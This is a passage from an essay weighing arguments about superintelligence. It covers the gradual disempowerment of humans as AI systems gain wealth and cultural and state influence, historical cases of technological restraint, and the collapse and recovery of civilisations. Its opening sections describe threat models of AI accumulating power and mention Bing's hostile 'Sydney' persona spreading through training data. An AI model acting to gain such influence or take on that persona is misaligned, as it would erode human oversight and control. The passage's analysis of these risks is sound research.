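The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems come to hold wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital and reinvest everything, so that their wealth grows by 10% a year, while human wealth grows by 5% because people spend some of their income. After 99 years the AI systems would own half of everything, and people would have lost a great deal of influence. But people would not be poor, because human wealth would have grown to about 125 times its starting level. If the law never let AI systems own anything,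 people would keep all the wealth on paper, but their control of it would still depend on whether the systems managing it served their interests. Even according to the reply, most of the capital income would go to a small minority of people.

Culture, too, has always needed people to pass it on, so beliefs and customs that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear. AI systems can now also create and spread ideas, and an idea that spreads well among machines could survive even if it harmed people.

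Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023 an erratic and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies later reproduced the same personality with little prompting.

According to the reply, people with money would still decide which culture succeeds, and would copy those who were visibly doing well. But people already spend much of their money and time on things that make them worse off, and the argument fails if they lose their economic power. The change could also start before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working with AI assistants may outcompete those working alone, even when the results do not reflect their own values.

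States have had to bargain with their citizens because they needed taxes and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can use their judgement. An automated state would need less of this cooperation, and better surveillance could help it stop protests before they began. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

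*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well provided for, not living in abject poverty as the paper claims, but their political influence is limited. The two countries are therefore a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Oil wealth has not disempowered Norway's citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs their labour. A tax on AI would solve only part of the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

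*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. The leaders of the dominant countries and companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and honest AI advisers could warn them before they lost it. The reply guesses that, if AI does what it is meant to, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few of them. The difference would matter a lot to those few, but everyone else would still live under both a superintelligence and the people who own it.

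People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that speeds it up and none that slows it down. He expects people to organise against AI before or during its deployment, possibly with serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to coordinate. Resistance is likely to work best early, because a strike hurts only an employer who still needs workers, but fewer people will feel the need to resist then.

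People can depend on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while remaining able to change the rules or replace whoever decides. To keep that ability if their work were no longer needed, they might rely on AI representatives to argue for their interests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people in this position to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have sincere human advocates. However good the advocates are, they still have to persuade the city's residents, some of whom want the forest.

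## Whether technologies have been given up

If people could decline to build a superintelligence, or could give up the technology that leads to it, nobody would have to live under one. The second premise of the sceptic's argument is that nobody can withdraw a technology once someone has developed it. History can test this premise, but a society can give up a technology in different senses. It may lose the knowledge (the facts and designs that people can look up), lose the working capacity (the trained people, equipment and materials needed to make it now), or just stop using it.

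Supersonic passenger travel ended in 2003, when Concorde made its last flight, and the ability to provide it faded as crews and mechanics moved to other work. But the drawings still exist, and engineers now know more about supersonic flight than Concorde's designers did.

A ban on a technology needs to remove only its use or the capacity to produce it, not the knowledge of how to make it. That knowledge rarely disappears from a functioning society, although isolation or collapse can destroy it. The claim that technologies are never given up is therefore nearly right if giving one up means erasing the knowledge.

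### Guns in Japan

The most famous example of a country giving up a technology is probably wrong. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described it in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews, Europeans brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths soon improved them, and by 1575 guns had beaten swords in battle. After 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years, until an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A giant step back* (1979), Perrin believed this proved that people can control technology.

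Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from gun registers. In 1687 farmers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals such as boar and deer. An order of 1588 required farmers to hand over all their weapons, including guns, but officials mainly wanted swords, which marked out the warrior class.

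Guns disappeared from battle in Japan because there were hardly any battles. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who says peace did not so much halt or reverse the gunpowder revolution as make it irrelevant. Gunmaking shrank, and the Japanese kept their old matchlocks though they had known of the newer flintlock since 1643. They never lost the knowledge of how to make guns, and they kept a reduced capacity that they rebuilt once foreign navies threatened them. Japan therefore can't show that a society will give up a weapon it needs. Dafoe used Japan to show that competition ends a country's refusal of a technology, but it is a poor example of that too, because Japan had not refused guns.

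Enomoto describes a less famous kind of restraint that fits the evidence better. Lords and villagers both had guns, but they mostly kept to an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them only as signals, and lords who broke the understanding risked losing their legitimacy. Both sides, however, expected to go on living together under a central government that punished private violence severely.

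### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people are largely wrong when they say, as they often do, that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People usually pass it on by working together. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to go through something like the original invention again.

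*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, gives part of the evidence, which comes from the history of the bomb and from interviews with its designers. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the first bomb, because the job would be too easy. In the end, Los Alamos needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had help from scientists who had worked on the original, and it also took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it.

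These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to produce plutonium, and war had devastated the Soviet Union. A later American case is better evidence of how much tacit knowledge matters. By 2000 the United States had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country had plenty of money and nuclear physicists.

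Uninventing nuclear weapons would delay their return but not permanently prevent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. A few years' delay would still be valuable if other countries could use it to notice and stop the attempt.

The need for tacit knowledge would protect people less against AI than against nuclear weapons. Training a leading model takes skills that developers mostly learn from each other, but a trained model is a computer file. Someone who steals a copy gets the finished system without learning how to train one, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb that Fuchs described. AI systems that do research may also acquire some of this know-how, and every copy would then keep it even if all the human experts retired.

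South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme ended in 1990. Technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and shredded most of the technical documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors then checked his account.

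South Africa's bombs had lost most of their value by then, because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. The government also wanted to escape its isolation, and some historians think it didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit the weapons. The country gave up most of its weapons capacity but kept the enriched uranium, and no later government has tried to rebuild the bombs.

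Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this kind of change as the "unmaking" of a whole system. A country has to break up the bombs and the materials, skills and institutions behind them, and change what the weapons mean to people. The more of this it does, the harder it becomes to go back. South Africa went a long way in this direction, but nine other countries still have nuclear weapons. Its decision shows that one country can give up its weapons alone, but is far from showing that all the owners could.

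### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its own biological weapons programme in 1969, under President Nixon. Germs seemed slow and unpredictable as weapons, and the country could rely on its nuclear arsenal to deter attacks. The convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system.

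The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme existed.

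The treaty therefore failed for nearly two decades to remove the Soviet Union's capacity to use these weapons, and other countries could not prove that the capacity remained. The Soviet Union never used them in a war, but that kind of restraint would be little comfort with superintelligence, because building the system may be almost the same as using it.

### Clones and edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments quickly moved to prevent the cloning of people. According to thecis.ca (2025), most countries, including Germany, France and Canada, now ban reproductive human cloning outright. A few groups have claimed to have cloned a baby, but nobody has confirmed such a birth.

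In 2013 researchers in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys. Cloning methods are much closer to working in people than they were in 1997, but scientists have still refrained from using them to produce a child. They have given up little by doing so. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, few parents want a copy of an existing person, and fertility clinics can help most couples in safer ways.

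The restraint on editing embryos was weaker. In 2015 scientists at an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make babies with edited genes until the safety problems had been dealt with and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called *CCR5*. A third edited child was born the following year.

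He Jiankui edited embryos with a method that thousands of laboratories already knew, worked with a small team and kept the pregnancies quiet, so outsiders had little chance of stopping him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody confirmed another birth from an edited embryo over the next several years. The norm against such births failed to prevent the first violation but probably discouraged others. Commercial interest remains, though. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe.

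### Mirror life

Mirror organisms are a more recent case, and one closer to superintelligence, because scientists want to prevent something that nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules can exist in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would have the opposite forms. Because immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

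In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror life. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they also released a 299-page technical report and estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. Making a mirror organism had been a long-term goal for several of them until their own analysis changed their minds. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a ban by outsiders would be, because these scientists had something to lose.

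Others have since taken up the warning. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world have begun to discuss it, and Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) describes a campaign to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, says the research organisation RAND published a strategy in July 2026 for stopping anyone in the world from creating mirror life. It also mentions a warning from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers and a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

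Most measures against mirror life are proposals, including refusing to fund work on mirror organisms, checking orders for unusual biological ingredients and limiting what AI systems may help with. Supporters of these measures generally want to allow research on mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting drugs. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, warns that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect. The danger is also uncertain. According to kz24.news, British advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system more easily but also be less able to infect ordinary cells.

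Scientists have shown that they can agree to stop developing a technology before companies or armies depend on it. But they haven't yet had to keep their agreement on mirror cells when making one is cheap and one laboratory in a thousand still wants to try.

### Two attempts to count

Individual cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is. The research group AI Impacts has tried to collect cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to other people. It excludes cases where people gave up a technology because it didn't work or because it threatened them directly. The researchers searched the literature, asked others for suggestions and examined a few promising cases in detail.

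AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, had investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, laws and costly safety rules |
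| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms can outweigh very large gains, especially when regulations support them. Scientists have particular influence early on. For years they treated geoengineering research as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

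Limiting use can also slow development. The cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction were 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost to about 11% of its starting level, but an industry that stopped after two would still be at 64%. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power. New safety rules and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply, and the high cost then discouraged further building.

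AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that the United States built no new nuclear power plant between 1978 and 2023, while most other industries kept advancing. This 45-year gap can't refute Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which sets no deadline, but it shows that one field can nearly stand still for decades while the rest of science continues. Most existing plants kept running, so this was a halt rather than a reversal.

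AI Impacts is least sure about who could have collected the value of these technologies. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the whole world, and a drug company would not necessarily have sold more vaccines by finishing a month earlier. If no single actor expected to gain much, the people who held back had less incentive to go ahead than the technologies' total value suggests.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, came to the much more pessimistic conclusion that "prohibitions are in effect postponements". *The Futility of Prohibition* describes his attempt to find every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years, a survey he also used in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. He counted only official bans by a nation, religious group or whole culture, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, including bans on ocean-going ships in Ming China and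 on silk reeling in Italy, but most were much shorter, and they became shorter as technology sped up.

Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had ended, so it would show bans getting shorter over time even if they weren't. Suppose a ban is equally likely to last any length of time up to 200 years, whenever it starts. By 2010, nearly all the bans from 1810 would have ended, after an average of about 100 years. Of the bans from 1970, only those that lasted less than 40 years would have ended, so their average would be about 20. The chart would also leave out the most successful recent bans, because they are still in force.

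One of Kelly's longest examples is a ban on guns in Japan that never really happened. Most of his others come from single countries or groups, and he notes that a technology banned in one place can thrive in another. His survey is therefore good evidence that one country or group refusing a technology doesn't stop it elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about a halt that includes everyone able to go ahead. Besides, many supporters of abstaining want only a postponement.

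Neither survey can show what share of temptations people resist, because nobody knows how many there have been. Ten cases of restraint would be impressive out of 20 serious temptations, but not out of 2,000. A technology that scientists quietly decided against leaves no product, no law and often no written record. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that history contains a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even when many at the time thought them inevitable. Its author, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, has compiled a long list of possible cases, but he describes his ratings of how strong the restraint was as subjective.

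Gaps in the record can mislead in either direction. If many decisions to hold back go unrecorded, people hold back more often than Kelly's count suggests. But secret violations go unrecorded too. If Pasechnik had not defected, biological weapons might still look like a technology that every major power gave up in the 1970s. Societies may also have abandoned some technologies because they worked badly, not out of restraint. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars partly because their batteries were poor.

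### What makes restraint last

Countries also reversed course on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when scientists found that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits that countries later tightened into a near-complete ban. According to thecis.ca, every country ratified it, and the ozone layer has recovered significantly. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making one of the banned chemicals again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

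Much of the difference between these cases seems to come from how much people could gain from the technology, how many could pursue it, how easily others would notice and whether it had a good substitute. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Able actors | Would others notice? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bombs | Low by 1990 | One government | Probably | Diplomacy | Held since 1991 |
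| Biological weapons | Modest | Many states | Often not | Other weapons | Soviet Union broke the treaty |
| Human cloning | Low | Specialist laboratories | Perhaps after a birth | Fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Edited babies | Modest | Many laboratories | Perhaps after a birth | Embryo screening | Broken in 2018 |
| CFCs | High | Many companies | Yes, from air samples | Other chemicals | Mostly held |
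| Mirror life | Low so far | Very few laboratories | Unclear | Mirror molecules | Too early to tell |

Superintelligence does worst on the first. Companies and governments expect it to bring enormous wealth and power, and AI Impacts thinks its owners could keep more of the value than a nuclear plant's owners could. When AI Impacts published its findings, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion, so the group's three cases looked large by comparison. The leading companies now spend several times that. None of the cases in the table involves every major power giving up a weapon it believed would decide a war. If Aguirre is right that the gain is an illusion, superintelligence belongs with the technologies that aren't worth having, but the people in charge would have to believe him before they acted differently.

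More encouragingly, few actors can build frontier AI for now. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, many kinds of specialist, a lot of money and somewhere to test the bomb. Frontier AI is similarly demanding, but people disagree about how long that will last. If training methods keep getting cheaper, superintelligence will become more like an edited embryo, which a small team can produce in private.

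It is also unclear how easily others would notice a violation. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence could follow South Africa's bomb programme in some detail, even though it was small and secret. Big data centres are hard to hide too, but AI Impacts warns that a centre training a dangerous system might look much like one updating a search engine. Without the inspections that treaty proposals for AI call for, a ban on superintelligence could end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, which every member could claim to be obeying.

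Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what people want from it. Specialised AI might find many of the same medicines, much as chemists can make mirror molecules without creating a mirror organism. But a government that wants to overpower its rivals can't do so with a program that predicts protein shapes. CFCs were easier to replace because people only wanted cold food and working spray cans, and other chemicals worked nearly as well.

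Restraint on AI would also start later than AI Impacts would like. A taboo works best when a field is small, as geoengineering was, but thousands of researchers have already built their careers on AI. Some of the field's most respected scientists, including Hinton, support a ban on superintelligence. They resemble the biologists who turned against mirror life, except that others have already invested heavily in the work these AI scientists want to stop.

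The biggest difference between superintelligence and these other technologies may be how many failures the world can withstand. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents most of them from being built removes most of the risk. The world also survived a large Soviet germ weapons programme and the birth of three gene-edited children. A single superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, and AI Impacts concludes that if so, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Mirror life may be the only other case here with the same problem, and the restraint on it is less than two years old.

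## Whether civilisations return to less developed states

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four patterns. The first is extinction. In the second, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In the third, a plateau, technology stops advancing near or somewhat above its present level. In the fourth, posthumanity, the human condition changes fundamentally, for instance because people live for many centuries.

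None of these is a world that goes back to a simpler state and stays there. Bostrom considers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible one that people would survive. He notes that all the collapses in history were local, and that a local collapse matters little to humanity as a whole if other advanced societies carry on.

He also doubts that collapse and recovery could alternate for ever. Whatever caused the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every new civilisation but never so strong that it killed everyone. If each cycle had a one-in-ten chance of ending the pattern, through either extinction or a civilisation that lasted, the chance of the pattern continuing for 20 cycles would be about 12%, and for 50 cycles about 0.5%.

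The sceptic's third premise is that civilisations do not *willingly* return to less developed states. Many societies have lost skills, cities and even writing without wanting to. This section starts with those losses because they show whether development can reverse and how long it takes to resume.

### Losing skills by accident

The best-known theory of how a society can lose skills by accident comes from Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, and concerns Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from about the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappeared from the island's sites at roughly the same time. When Europeans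 arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Their neighbours across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn canoes.

Henrich, an anthropologist, suggested that the island had too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Learners typically fall short of this teacher by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few lucky or inventive ones do better than the teacher. The next generation then copies the best of them. In a large group the best learner is likely to be very good, which makes up for the usual loss in copying. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

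−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners. The logarithm, ln *N*, reflects the fact that the best result in a group improves as the group grows, but more and more slowly.

Skill declines when the number of learners, *N*, is below e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 616 learners for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 1,674 for a harder skill with α/β = 8. Each further increase of one in the ratio multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 people included about 800 learners of any one skill, after excluding children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. With 800 learners, people would keep getting better at the easier skill and worse at the harder one. This fits the finding that Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared.

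Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the evidence. They point out that in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents rather than from the most skilled craftsman. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or do whatever most people do, group size does not affect skill. When learners copy people at random, group size matters only within a certain range. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had already objected that such models make strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn. A group that loses its best teachers can also practise more. If its members get worse at fishing with nets, they may accept a smaller catch or eat something else, whereas Henrich assumes that they will switch to a simpler tool.

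Their objection to the evidence is harder to answer. The only objects that Tasmanians certainly stopped making were bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and necklaces of pierced shells, all of which take more skill. The evidence that they once fished is also in doubt, because Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

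Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies, mostly of other societies, that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as a risky environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. Henrich responds to people who blame Tasmania's cool, wet climate by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. It was colder, but its people, who were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

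Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is visibly better. If they copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies a better performer, and several laboratory experiments have found that larger or better-connected groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues add that census population can be the wrong measure, because neighbouring peoples who exchange ideas form one large pool of learners. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since that pool is much harder to measure than a population. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Henrich et al*,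 called the "Tasmanian effect" a red herring.

The model is therefore better evidence of how skills *can* decay than of what happened in Tasmania. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) argues more generally that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill by chance. A connected world of eight billion people is in little danger of forgetting how to farm, but some of the most advanced skills have few practitioners. If a skill with a ratio of 7 had 5,000 practitioners and a disaster killed nine-tenths of them, the remaining 500 would be too few to maintain it.

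### Britain after Rome and Greece after the palaces

Britain after the end of Roman rule, in about 410, is a clearer example of a society that became simpler. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins collected the archaeological evidence in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). In Roman times, even ordinary households had good pottery from large workshops. New coins stopped arriving early in the fifth century, and nobody minted coins in Britain again for about two hundred years. Potters stopped using the wheel for almost three hundred years. After Roman rule, people built almost entirely in wood. By these measures, parts of Britain were simpler than they had been before the Romans came, when some British kings issued their own coins.

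The decline was uneven. In 2025 Christopher Loveluck and colleagues reported that sediments at Aldborough, in Yorkshire, contain traces of lead and iron production from throughout the fifth century, and that production fell sharply only after about 550. Pottery may have declined earlier because so much of it depended on the army and the coins that paid its soldiers. When the pay stopped, the big workshops lost their customers, and potters had little reason to train apprentices.

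In the eastern Mediterranean, several states failed within a few decades of 1200 BC. The Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, broke up. The trading city of Ugarit burned, and so did the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, where scribes had kept accounts in a script called Linear B. Without palaces there were no accounts to keep, and the Greeks had no writing for roughly 400 years. One count of known settlements in Greece falls from about 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. Small, poor villages leave few traces, so archaeologists have probably missed many of the later settlements, and the real fall may have been less steep.

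Both regions recovered with help from their neighbours. The Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities on the coast of Lebanon had suffered less in the crisis. In the 670s the English abbot Benedict Biscop sent to Gaul for masons and glassmakers to build his monastery at Wearmouth, and according to the historian Bede, the glassmakers taught the English their craft. A worldwide collapse would leave no neighbours able to help, so we can learn little from these cases about how long it would last.

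### Why complex societies fail

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, roads and armies, all of which need food and energy. Because people tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, later ones bring less benefit for the same resources.

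Suppose a kingdom digs three canals, and each takes 30 units of grain a year to maintain. The first adds 100 units to the harvest, the second 50 and the third 25. The third canal loses five units a year, but the kingdom may keep it because some farmers depend on it and some officials owe their jobs to it. If the kingdom goes on like this, it will have less and less to spare when a drought or an invasion comes. On Tainter's account, collapse can then be a reasonable way to save resources, at least for those who supported the complexity and got little in return.

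Nobody can measure the whole complexity of a society, let alone the return on it, so people may infer from a society's collapse alone that its returns had fallen. A new source of energy can also raise returns again, as coal did during the Industrial Revolution. Tainter's theory describes a pressure that societies sometimes escape, and we can't use it to predict when any of them will fail.

Tainter also thought that rivals prevent a society from becoming simpler. If a modern state broke down, a neighbour would absorb it or other countries would support it, so he expected any future collapse to be global. Dafoe's account of competition similarly implies that a country that simplifies alone is vulnerable to those that do not.

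Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, puts more of the blame on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling energy and labour. He argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could seize food that stores well, such as grain, and keep the best weapons for themselves, and where their subjects had nowhere else to go. The rulers then took more and more and fought each other for the top positions, which weakened the society until a drought, a disease or an invasion caused it to collapse.

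Kemp claims that collapse often left ordinary people better off. They no longer had to pay taxes or fight for a ruler, and their skeletons suggest that many became healthier. In Britain, men averaged about 169 cm in height in the Roman period and about 172 cm in the early Middle Ages. People who eat well and avoid disease in childhood tend to grow taller. But many people moved to England from the Continent after Roman rule ended, and they may have been taller anyway. Where populations fell, the survivors also had more land each. The average height of the next generation does not reflect how many people died in famines or raids, so Kemp's claim is more convincing for later generations than for the people who lived through a collapse.

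If Kemp is even partly right, life in a less developed society is not always worse, and the subjects of a harsh state had good reason to leave it. This weakens the premise that nobody goes back willingly, because rulers and subjects may have wanted different things. But Kemp doesn't recommend a collapse today. He expects it would be far worse than the ancient ones, because most people now rely on distant suppliers for food and medicine, few know how to farm, and a failing government might have nuclear weapons.

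### Whether survivors would rebuild

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover even if a disaster killed 99% of people. About 80 million would be left, roughly the world population in the early first millennium BC. Unlike people then, they would have libraries, modern crops and many tools, and they would know that an industrial society is possible. The population would return to eight billion in about 460 years if it grew by 1% a year, or in about 4,600 years at 0.1%.

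Some historical evidence suggests that even catastrophes do not return civilisations to less developed states. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, but Europe kept its mills, universities and mechanical clocks. Hiroshima regained its former population little more than a decade after the atomic bomb, although it had help from the rest of Japan.

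Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, asked in 2020 whether the survivors of a disaster would live long enough to rebuild. She considered disasters that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Even the worst of these would leave about 800,000 people alive, and stored food and supplies would give many of them time to learn to grow food. She concluded that such a disaster was very unlikely to lead directly to extinction.

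Regaining industry would be harder than surviving. People invented farming independently in about ten parts of the world, so survivors who had lost it would probably reinvent it. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and spread before any other region might have started its own, so nobody knows whether it was likely or lucky. But survivors would not have to reinvent everything, because they could take apart old machines and read about the rest.

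Survivors of a collapse would have less fuel within easy reach. British industry grew on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned most of the coal and oil that was easiest to extract. The world still has about a trillion tonnes of coal that companies could profitably mine, or about 120 years' supply at the present rate, and some of it is near the surface. Survivors could also take refined metal from ruins, use rivers for power and smelt iron with charcoal, as part of Brazil's steel industry still does. Making charcoal requires a lot of forest, so growth would probably be slower. MacAskill considers this a reason to leave easily accessible coal in the ground. The problem would get worse with each collapse, which is another reason to doubt that civilisation could rise and fall for ever.

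Some know-how would be lost as well. Biscop needed living glassmakers, and an advanced chip factory depends on thousands of specialists and suppliers. Survivors would probably have railways long before they had modern chips. A collapse could therefore delay superintelligence by centuries. But if people recovered fully, they would face the same decision again, and they might still have today's papers on neural networks.

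### People who chose a simpler life

Examples of a willing return are harder to find. About 5,300 years ago, people in much of Britain largely stopped growing cereals and went back to gathering hazelnuts, according to a 2012 study of dated plant remains by Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller. They kept their cattle and pigs. A worsening climate may have made grain unreliable, in which case they changed out of necessity. They do not seem to have given up large projects, because their descendants raised the large stones at Stonehenge while cereals were still rare.

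In the eighteenth century, many of the Cheyenne of North America left their farming villages to hunt bison on the Great Plains. They hunted on horseback, which was impossible before Europeans brought horses to the continent. Although they moved backwards on a simple scale from hunting to farming to industry, they had adopted a new technology that made hunting a better way to live.

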